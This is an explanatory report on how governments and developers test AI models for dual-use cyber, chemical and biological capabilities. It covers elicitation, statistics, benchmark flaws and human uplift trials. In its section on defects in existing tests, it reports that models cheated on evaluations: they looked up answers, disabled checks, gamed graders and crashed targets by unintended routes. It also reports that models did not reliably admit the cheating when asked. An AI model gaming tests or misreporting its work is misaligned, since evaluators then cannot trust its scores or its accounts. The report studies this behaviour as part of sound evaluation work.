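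Preregistration makes that harder. Testers write down their planned experiments, and even draft the results report, before they receive the model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as best practice. The paper comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

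The tasks must then represent the claim being tested. Testers can rarely carry out the real misuse, so they use substitute tasks. CAISI's 2025 draft sorts these by how closely they match the misuse.

| Test task | Example | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Close match | An authorised attempt to break into a real computer system | Direct evidence of what the model could do for an attacker |
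| Safe proxy | Helping someone make a harmless biological agent with properties like a weapon's | Nearly direct evidence, if the harmless version needs the same skills |
| One step of the misuse | Finding and fixing a simple flaw in a piece of malware | Failure suggests that the model would also fail at the whole task |
| Similar skills | Ordinary use of the model in biology laboratories | A rough estimate, which could be far out |
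| Much easier task | A basic science quiz | Failure is reassuring, but success shows little |

Easier tasks are better for ruling danger out than for proving it. A model that fails a basic chemistry quiz is unlikely to plan a difficult synthesis, but one that passes may still be useless in a laboratory. The U.S. AI Safety Institute therefore recommended starting with cheap automated tests and moving to more precise, expensive ones if the results were worrying or unclear.

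Testers also need a human baseline. Without one, they can't tell whether a model's score indicates any uplift. The baseline has to include enough people, because in a group of three, one unusually good volunteer can make the model look harmless.

Testers have to state how much effort they put into elicitation, since a determined attacker may put in more and get better results. In its draft, CAISI asks testers to allow for that gap when they interpret the result, and suggests that developers leave a margin of safety.

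Careless tuning causes the opposite error. If testers adjust their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score, they may find wording that suits only those questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests exploring with two to five questions, tuning on 70–80% of the set, and keeping the other 20–30% for the final score.

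That protection makes the final score less precise, because a 600-question test might leave only 150 questions for it. For a model scoring 67%, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score, would then be almost four points, compared with about two if the testers used all 600 questions. The network accepts that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that a very large test needs a smaller share for tuning.

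Models can also answer the same question differently each time. This happens even at "temperature zero", the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because of how a company's servers group requests. A single run can miss an ability that another run would reveal. Testers who repeat runs have to say how they combined the results. If a model solves each of ten tasks once in ten attempts, its average score is 10%, but it has solved 100% of the tasks at least once.

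Testers must also check the scoring. Many tests use a second AI model as the grader, and the network recommends comparing a sample of its marks with human ones. It also recommends reading transcripts, especially of failed runs, which may show that the model misread the instructions or refused to answer. These checks help testers catch faults that lower the score, such as a badly configured server, and cheating that raises it.

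Finally, the report should contain enough detail for another team to repeat the test and explain any difference in scores. It should give the exact versions of the model and the test, the company that hosted the model, the prompts and settings, the state of the safeguards and the uncertainty in the score. It should also include any sign that the model recognised the test, since the model might behave differently in real use.

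### NIST's guidance and its status

NIST has published three voluntary documents that cover much of this ground, but only one of them has got past the drafting stage.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | Managing the risk that people will misuse a model | Second draft, January 2025; consultation closed in March 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | Running automated benchmarks | First draft, January 2026; comments closed on 31 March 2026 |
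| AI 800-3 | Analysing results with statistical models | Published in February 2026 |

AI 800-1 is the most relevant to dual-use capabilities. The threat profiles and the list of substitute tasks come from it, and it has separate appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber attacks. CAISI revised it after comments from more than 70 experts. The draft took its definition of a dual-use model from Biden's order, which Trump rescinded five days after the second draft appeared. The consultation closed on 15 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*. NIST's list of the centre's news and publications, maintained up to June 2026, includes no final version.

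AI 800-2 is a practical manual for technical staff. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the manual's three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Researchers pressed for more during the consultation. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), for example, offered findings on how reliably AI agents perform. In July 2026 the international network was still citing the first draft.

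The most detailed guidance therefore covers automated benchmarks, the cheapest kind of test. CAISI accepts that they can't meet every objective, and the network's guide leaves out uplift studies, attempts to break safeguards and the interpretation of results. A later draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes how an organisation can combine several tests to assess AI for its own purposes, which is a different problem from judging what an attacker could do.

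### What the statistics change

AI 800-3 deals with a mistake that is easy to make with any benchmark, which is to treat a small difference in scores as a real difference in ability. Suppose that two models take a 600-question test, and model A scores 67% while model B scores 62%. If the questions are unrelated and chance affects each model's answers separately, the standard error of the difference is

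√(0.67 × 0.33 / 600 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 600) ≈ 0.028, or about 2.8 points.

The usual 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured gap, here from about −0.4 to 10.4 points. Because the interval includes zero, the five-point gap may be due to chance.

If both models answered the same questions, testers can estimate the gap more precisely by comparing the results question by question, because the models will usually find many of the same questions hard. If the correlation between their results were 0.5, the standard error would fall to about 2.0 points and the interval would run from about 1 to 9, so the gap would probably be real. An outsider needs the results for each question to make this calculation, and many reports give only the totals.

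Related questions cause the opposite problem. Suppose the 600 questions come in 60 groups of ten, and each group concerns one computer program. A model that understands the program will tend to do well on all ten questions, so the tenth adds less information than the first. If results within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the uncertainty grows as though the test had fewer questions. The adjustment, called the design effect, is

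1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7.

The 1 stands for each question's own variation, and the rest for the variation it shares with the other nine in its group. Dividing 600 by 3.7 gives an effective sample of about 162 questions. In the simple comparison of A and B, the standard error rises from 2.8 to 5.3 points, and the interval widens to about −5 to 15. Testers using this method would need about 700 unrelated questions, or 2,600 in groups of ten, to barely distinguish the models.

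NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* also distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Security officials usually want generalized accuracy, because an attacker will ask the model different questions from the 600 in the test.

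The distinction affects how testers should spend their money. Suppose two-thirds of the variation in model A's results comes from some questions being harder than others, and one-third from inconsistent answers to the same question. With one run of 600 unrelated questions, the standard error is about 1.1 points for benchmark accuracy and 1.9 for generalized accuracy. Ten runs cut the first to about a third of a point, but the second only to 1.6. To reduce the error in generalized accuracy much further, testers need to add new questions.

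NIST suggests analysing results with a generalized linear mixed model, which rests on the same basic idea as CAISI's method for DeepSeek V4 Pro. When NIST tried the technique on 22 language models and three benchmarks, the estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averaging but had narrower confidence intervals. The technique relies on more assumptions about the data than simple averaging does, although testers can check some of them.

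The results also showed that on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. A threshold such as "solves expert-level problems" could therefore depend on a label that gives officials little information about the model.

The models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, but they answered individual questions about simple tables more consistently than questions about logical fallacies. That difference would matter to an attacker, because repeated attempts help only with problems that a model sometimes solves.

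### Defects in tests already in use

Statistical methods can't fix a test that marks correct answers wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults for models to repair, became a standard measure of coding ability after OpenAI released it in August 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers stop using it. The company had audited 27.6% of the problems, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had checks that rejected working repairs.

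Those percentages imply that at least 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set, are flawed. A model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%. OpenAI noted that the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the flawed problems may explain part of the apparent slowdown.

OpenAI also found that models had trained on the problems and their solutions, which would raise their scores. The flawed checks lowered scores, but the two errors don't simply cancel, because a check that accepts only the original programmer's repair favours a model that remembers that repair over one that works out a different one.

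Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now rates the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, can run 484 of the 500 problems on its own equipment, while CAISI has used 498, so their totals come from slightly different sets of problems. CAISI still included the benchmark in its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro two months after OpenAI's warning. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it has audited that benchmark too. Epoch has also had to correct FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

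Models can also get high scores by cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) defines this as exploiting a gap between what testers want to measure and how they built the test. The paper describes two forms of cheating. In solution contamination, a model finds information that gives away the answer. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task.

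CAISI built an AI tool to search its old test records for successful cheating, and people checked every case the tool reported.

| Test | What the models did | Successful cases | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 hacking puzzles | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 4 | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 problems | Looked up later versions of the code | 2 | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 problems | Disabled checks or wrote code to suit the scoring | 5 | 0.2% |
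| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version with 15 tasks | Disrupted the target without using the intended flaw | Several; exact count not given | 4.8% |

The shares are lower bounds because the tool may have missed some cases. They also come from different sets of models, so they can't show which model cheats most. In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a known flaw to trap a server in an endless loop. Instead, it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding, and the automatic scoring counted this as a success.

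Failed attempts were much more common. On Cybench, models have to find a secret string of text by breaking into a system or examining files. All 14 models that CAISI checked tried at least once to guess the string instead, and none succeeded.

UK AISI found similar behaviour in newer models in 2026. It gave hacking puzzles to GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, and all of them tried to cheat, CyberScoop reported. They did not reliably admit it when asked, so testers can't depend on a model's own account. AISI counted attempts to cheat, while CAISI's percentages include only successes, so the AISI result doesn't show that cheating has become more successful.

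Cheating is harder to interpret in a dual-use test than in an ordinary coding test. A model that crashes a server by an unintended route has not shown that it can exploit the flaw being tested, but a crash might be all a real attacker wants. Testers should record such results separately rather than count them as successes or discard them.

Cutting off the internet prevents many of these shortcuts and helps contain the test, but it can make the test less realistic, since an attacker would have a connection. CAISI left the connection on for SWE-bench Verified so that models could install the software they needed.

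### Contamination and withheld data

Contamination means that a model has access to answers it should have to work out. It can happen during training, if the data includes the test questions or similar ones, or during the test, if the model can look up the answers. Using new questions prevents contamination during training but not always during the test. CAISI once left the answer to a Cybench puzzle in a configuration file, and models found it.

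Testers can reduce both problems by withholding their questions and answers, but a question may not stay secret after its first use. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it receives the question and could train the next model on it, deliberately or by accident. Testers need to run the model themselves, get a reliable promise that the developer will not keep their questions, or write new ones each time.

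NIST has started a programme to test AI models on withheld data. Its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (July 2026) describes two groups of volunteers. Data providers supply a dataset that nobody else can get and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, which NIST tests on the same data with the same scoring. The data providers learn how leading models perform on their problem, and the model providers learn how their models compare with those of their rivals.

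NIST will publish each model's name, task, score and uncertainty. The private data and the models get the same protection as controlled unclassified information, the government's category for sensitive material below the level of official secrets. NIST plans to expand in four phases, from very few additional tests to hundreds.

The programme started with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. None measures an attacker's skill. NIST's *FAQs* also warn that results on so few tasks may not carry over to new ones. The programme still shows that an agency can publish named scores without publishing the questions.

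### Three designs for secrecy

A government can publish the whole test, publish the method but withhold the questions, or classify everything. Outsiders can check very different things in each case.

| Design | What an outsider can verify | What an outsider can't verify |
|---|---|---|
| All public | Whether the questions and answers are right, whether the scoring works, and whether another team gets the same result | Whether a model trained on the questions |
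| Public method, secret questions | Whether the claim, baseline, elicitation effort and statistics are reasonable, and whether the method works on other questions | Whether the particular questions and answers are right |
| All classified | What the agency announces and what action it takes | Whether the result deserves any confidence |

The defects found so far partly support both openness and secrecy. Models had trained on the solutions to SWE-bench Verified, which shows the danger of publishing everything. But openness also makes mistakes easier to find. Because the benchmark was public, OpenAI and Epoch could each examine the problems and reach their own judgement.

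Keeping tasks private prevents a model from memorising them, but the model can still exploit bad scoring the first time it sees a task. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench included private tasks, yet it had the highest rate of successful cheating in the table. The benchmark's developers later released a corrected version and publicly explained the loopholes. CAISI said it would adopt the changes, so public discussion of the method helped fix a partly private test.

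Publishing the method and withholding the questions therefore seems the best choice for most dual-use tests, although the public then has to trust the answer key. Testers could reduce that problem by giving the questions to an outside reviewer and publishing those they no longer use. Before each round, they could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the test file. If they later released the file, anyone could recalculate the code and confirm that nobody had changed the questions after seeing the scores.

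Testers can safely publish old questions only if they kept them secret just to stop models from learning the answers. Questions that reveal unrepaired software flaws or details of nuclear weapon design are still dangerous to publish. The U.S. AI Safety Institute allowed for such cases by suggesting that developers could share sensitive details only with national security authorities.

Even then, a government can keep the questions secret and still disclose how good the test is. The NSA could keep its classified benchmark secret while publishing the number of questions, how they are grouped, how long testers spent on elicitation, how many times they ran each task and how often a second grader disagreed with the first. Suppose it disclosed that the benchmark had 600 questions in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group. An outsider could then work out that a score of 67% might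 have exceeded a 62% threshold by luck.

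## Do test scores show what a malicious user could do? Evidence from biology and chemistry

An accurate score on a biology test is direct evidence only that a model can answer the questions. To use the model in an attack, a malicious user would have to ask it the right questions, get past its safeguards and notice its mistakes. The user would then have to do the laboratory work, combine many steps without attracting attention, and make something that caused harm despite existing defences. Failure at any of these points can stop the attack, so a model's score can rise a lot without the danger changing much.

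Testers have four main ways of studying this chain.

| Kind of test | What testers observe | What they still have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | Whether the model knows the answer | That a malicious user would ask the question and could use the answer |
| Expert red-teaming | Whether an expert can get dangerous help from the model | That somebody without the expert's knowledge could get it too |
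| Controlled trial on paper or a computer | Whether people answer or plan better with the model than without it | That they could carry out the plan |
| Laboratory trial | Whether people complete practical tasks more often with the model | That they could get the materials, join the tasks together and cause harm |

Even a laboratory trial has to stop at a harmless substitute.

### Question sets in virology

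The best-known question set is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers troubleshooting experiments. SecureBio created it in 2025 with the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC (Chow, *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*). Each question lists four to ten statements, and the candidate must identify all the true ones. Random guessing on a list of five would succeed about 3% of the time. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*).

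Even so, three dozen leading virologists averaged 22% on the portions they took. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of them, including on questions in their own specialities. By May 2026 the latest models were scoring between 55% and 61% on the 322 questions, about as well as teams of top virologists, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

Scores from different reports may not be comparable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 279 questions in the full test but uses only the 107 that need no images. Experts scored 21.1% on that subset. The developer warns readers not to treat the model's result as a score on the whole test.

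The VCT tests whether a model can work out why an experiment failed, which matters because people usually learn that skill in a laboratory. But the questions describe the problem in an expert's terms. A novice would have to notice that something had gone wrong, then describe it well enough for the model to help.

High scores also make a test less useful for comparing new models. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed several such tests with item response theory, the method CAISI used for DeepSeek. It found that many tasks no longer give useful information, and that recent gains are mostly on difficult tasks. Researchers think these are the tasks relevant to real dangers, but the connection is still a theory.

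### DualChem and the problem of refusals

In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a held-out test and the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISI. Scale had asked the government which area of national security to start with, and it chose chemistry. Experts wrote 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. Most earlier chemistry tests used openly harmful requests, but these questions could come from an honest chemist or a dangerous one.

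Scale tested about 30 models. They were generally right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models often rated the danger of the questions differently from the experts. They usually answered even the questions they recognised as potentially dual-use. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship.

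This result is worrying for safeguards, but it is weaker evidence about what a malicious user could achieve. The questions are ambiguous by design, so a model should answer some of them. Many of the answers were wrong, and a novice might not know which. Scale wants DualChem to help measure uplift, but that would also require a human baseline.

Other researchers have tried to score good judgement directly. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, combined 61 routine research tasks with 46 fictional ones that look like ordinary research but conceal a danger. A good model should help with the routine tasks and refuse the others. The chemistry benchmark in *onepot-Bench 0* (2026) uses a geometric mean to penalise models that refuse everything as well as models that refuse nothing. A model that refused every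 request would score 1 on the dangerous requests and 0 on the harmless ones, so its overall score would be √(1 × 0) = 0. The benchmark also has a category for models that reveal useful chemistry before they refuse, which a count of refusals would miss.

### What expert red-teaming adds

Red-teamers can follow up on answers, change their approach and look for dangers that a question set doesn't cover. Several biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies described alarming conversations to the New York Times, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said one chatbot "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". A novice doesn't need to know what to ask if a model supplies the next step unprompted.

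Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. Red-teaming can't easily settle that disagreement. Relman could recognise a good answer because he already understood the subject, and a novice might have followed a bad one. There was also no comparison group with only a search engine. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, accept that red-teaming can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but argue that it can't show whether non-experts in general would benefit. ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

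### Trials on paper and on computers

The early controlled trials found little benefit from using a model. RAND's trial of attack planning, published in 2024, had 15 teams and used models from summer 2023. Experts judged plans made with and without a model to be about equally workable. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 64% of the time.

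OpenAI published its own trial in January 2024 as part of building an early warning system for biological threats. It recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students, and gave half of each group access to GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest because they tested models much weaker than today's.

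Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect with models from 2025. They gave 57 novices questions and computer-based tasks from eight biology benchmarks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

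The multiple makes the novices sound more competent than they were. The commentary *Novice Uplift?* points out that their accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so they still got most answers wrong. The models often did better alone than with a novice in charge, as on the VCT, where the assisted novices scored 28%. The novices evidently failed to use the models' full ability because they asked poor questions or chose the wrong answers, which is a reason not to treat a model's score as its user's.

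UK AISI found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable procedure for recreating a virus with AI models as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Its internal studies also found that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, which is important but doesn't by itself show uplift.

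### The laboratory trial of 2025

The largest public trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), produced less alarming results. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

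For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants did five tasks alone that model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. The organisers gave them a goal for each task but no instructions. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks.

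Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). The group with models did better at four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without. The models also seemed to help people get started, and those who had them were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

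Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues ran a further, unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks. They estimated that a model made success at a single typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be anything from a reduction of about a quarter to considerably more than a doubling. For completing all three core tasks, the same analysis gave 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

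### What 153 people can rule out

The trial was too small to detect a doubling in the main measure. Suppose that 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone and that a model doubles this to 13.2%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting such an effect, called 80% power, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of people they need in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₂* − *p₁*)²,

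where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the false-alarm limit and 0.84 from the desired power. With these rates,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.066² ≈ 320.

A trial would need about 640 people in total, four times as many as took part. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement and needs fewer people, but they would still have needed about 250 in each group. They calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A null result was therefore likely even if the models had a large effect.

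The researchers had expected 18.8% of people to succeed without a model and 40.4% with one, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic about the novices. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. The forecasters predicted that 12% would succeed without a model and 27% with one.

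The trial gives better evidence of how many novices succeed than of how much the models help. Four of the 77 people succeeded, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 13%, less than half the forecast. Most people like these participants, using the models of mid-2025, would thus have failed to complete the core tasks within eight weeks. That is reassuring about a lone novice but less so about a large number of them, because a few people in each group succeeded.

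### Wrong advice or lack of practice

Many people attributed the null result to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists learn by doing experiments. If they were right, better chatbots might not help much. The participants' opinions gave this explanation some support, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

A later analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that bad advice was also a large part of the problem. It examined a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original study had counted 56 people in the group with models as getting this step right, and only 12 of them completed the task. But many of the 56 had requested several materials and later used the wrong ones, and only 29 had used a combination and method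 that could work. The success rate at the practical stage was therefore as high as 41% (12 out of 29), instead of 21% (12 out of 56).

The 41% may be too high for novices in general, because the people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, better models can correct planning errors. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. They expect future trials to find greater uplift, but only a new trial can show whether better plans lead to more finished experiments.

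*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that governments shouldn't rely on users' inexperience to prevent misuse, because its simplest forms need only basic laboratory skills. Many people with basic training already have those skills, but the Boston trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from a model than novices do, because they can ask better questions and spot wrong answers.

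### A larger trial in 2026

Amazon has since run a bigger trial, though it tested only written plans. Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 people with limited training and asked them to plan attacks in one of four fields. Some used an unreleased model from the start, some had only the internet, and some planned without the model and then revised their plans with it. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model.

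The researchers set their threshold before they saw the results. To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant and amount to at least 10% of the scoring scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. Experts also judged whether the model's instructions were as good as those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate.

| Field | Model's instructions rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
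|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The chemical and radiological results show that the quality of a model's answers may be a poor measure of uplift. The model's instructions were about equally good in both fields, but only the radiological plans improved enough to pass the threshold. Testers who looked only at the instructions would have missed this difference.

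The "no" results need some caution. Requiring improvement in both new and revised plans prevents false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss, and some revised chemical plans did show signs of improvement. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores depend on the experts' guesses about what would work. Amazon was also testing its own model, though it acted on the finding by retraining the model and changing its filters, and reported that the new version no longer passed the threshold.

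### How developers act without proof

Trump's June order sets a threshold only for cyber capabilities, so for biology and chemistry the main thresholds are the developers' own. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. In July 2025 the company gave ChatGPT agent this rating as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could provide such help. The rating triggered stronger safeguards, such as closer monitoring of conversations about biology.

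Anthropic uses two thresholds. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. CB-2 covers models that could help more capable users, such as a team with expert support, with new weapons that could do far more damage than past disasters. Anthropic had already adopted stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model could provide CB-1 help. Its own small trials, which found that the model helped people plan how to acquire a weapon, contributed to that decision.

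The Boston trial is directly relevant to CB-1 because it had people with little training attempt known techniques. It is nearly irrelevant to CB-2, because a model that can't teach a beginner to handle cells might still save a skilled team months of work on a new design.

Acting before there is proof makes sense if a mistake could kill many people and safeguards take a long time to build. METR (2026) notes that recent filters for weapons-related questions probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that waited for a trial to find danger might have nothing ready. But filters can also block honest scientists, and a company that acts whenever it can't rule out harm needs some idea of what evidence would justify loosening its safeguards. Critics who focus on marginal risk would add that the same effort might prevent more harm if it went into better defences.

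### STREAM, a standard for reporting

Outsiders can judge these decisions only if developers describe their tests properly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a 28-item checklist for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. The items fall into six categories: threat relevance, test construction and scoring, model elicitation, model results, human baseline, and interpretation of the results. The paper also includes worked examples of good reporting.

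If a developer announced that its model beat experts on a virology test, a reader using STREAM would check how many experts took part, what resources they had, whether they answered the same questions as the model, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. A developer that doesn't specify such a result could take reassurance from a low score but dismiss a high one as unrealistic.

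*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the STREAM checklist to three reports published earlier that year, before the standard existed. Gupta and colleagues noted that none of them met all the criteria. Given the timing, this shows where reporting was incomplete more than whether companies were hiding anything. A developer could also report a question set perfectly and still have no evidence about what a person would do with the answers. The first version of STREAM doesn't cover trials with people, where details such as the participants' training matter even more.

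### The trial that would settle more

A better trial would start with a precise question. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends replacing the vague phrase "human uplift study" with a statement of the AI system, outcome, participants and comparison. For the threat that CB-1 describes, the question could be how much a current model with its safeguards off increases the chance that people with basic biology training complete a harmless version of the whole workflow, compared with similar people who have the internet and ordinary software.

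The organisers would train everyone in the experimental group to use the models well. Participants in the Boston trial had four hours of general training. Of those with models, 40% never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped the model diagnose a failed experiment. The new trial would also need to make participants plan the work and connect the steps, which the Boston trial mostly did not require. Officials would have to decide before the trial began how large an effect would justify action.

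If success were as rare as in Boston, the trial would need the 640 people calculated above. The Boston trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per person, so 640 people would cost about $8 million at the same rate. The actual cost would probably be lower, because METR reports that most of the costs are fixed. A government could afford $8 million, though that is more than half of what Congress gives CAISI in a year. METR thinks staff are harder to find than money, since the Boston trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work.

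Researchers could also reduce the number of participants they need by choosing tasks of medium difficulty or allowing more time. If 30% succeeded without a model and 60% with one, about 40 people in each group would be enough. However, easier tasks would be less like a real attacker's work.

Timing is another problem, because developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the Boston trial was under way. METR therefore proposes a large trial about every six months, with quick question sets for each model in between. The trials would show whether the question sets still predicted what people could do. This schedule works for a model that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can tighten the safeguards after release, but not for an open-weight model.

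Governments have some experience with such trials. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial of cyber attacks that UK AISI commissioned, with 157 participants. But a trial for CB-2 would be much harder to run than any of these trials. The organisers would have to recruit teams of experts, who are scarce and expensive, and decide what counts as success at something nobody has done before. They would also need strict oversight, because a team that did very well might discover something dangerous.

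## Can tests give warning in time? Evidence from cyber capabilities

Tests of cyber capabilities are much quicker than trials with volunteers, because a computer can run many attempts at once and score the results. UK AISI has run the same cyber tests on successive models, so its results are the best public evidence on whether testing can warn governments in time.

A score gives early warning if it rises before the model can do the harm. Suppose an attack has 32 steps. If testers record only whether the model completes the attack, a model that gets stuck at step 5 and one that gets stuck at step 31 both score zero, and the next model's success will come as a surprise. Counting completed steps would show how close the second model had come. Testers also have to repeat the test often enough to catch the rise, and elicit the model's capabilities thoroughly each time.

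### Task length as a measure

UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. The tasks are self-contained problems, such as breaking into a web application or working out how a program functions without its source code. The institute timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It estimated the task length at which each model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

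In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when developers began to release models that reason at length before answering. The length would grow about 2.8-fold a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. METR's results for general software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

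Two models then exceeded both trends. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 23 months, yet Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only about six months after Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend line, and six tasks are too few to establish an eight-hour result. But even starting from 48 minutes, reaching eight hours at that rate would have taken more than 15 months.

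UK AISI said it couldn't tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend. It also couldn't measure how much further they might go, because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours. The measure that had shown the rise most clearly was therefore reaching its limit.

### Attacks on whole networks

Short tasks also leave out much of what an attacker does, such as moving between machines and recovering from mistakes. UK AISI therefore built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. It estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. The attacker starts with access to the network, and nobody defends it. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026.

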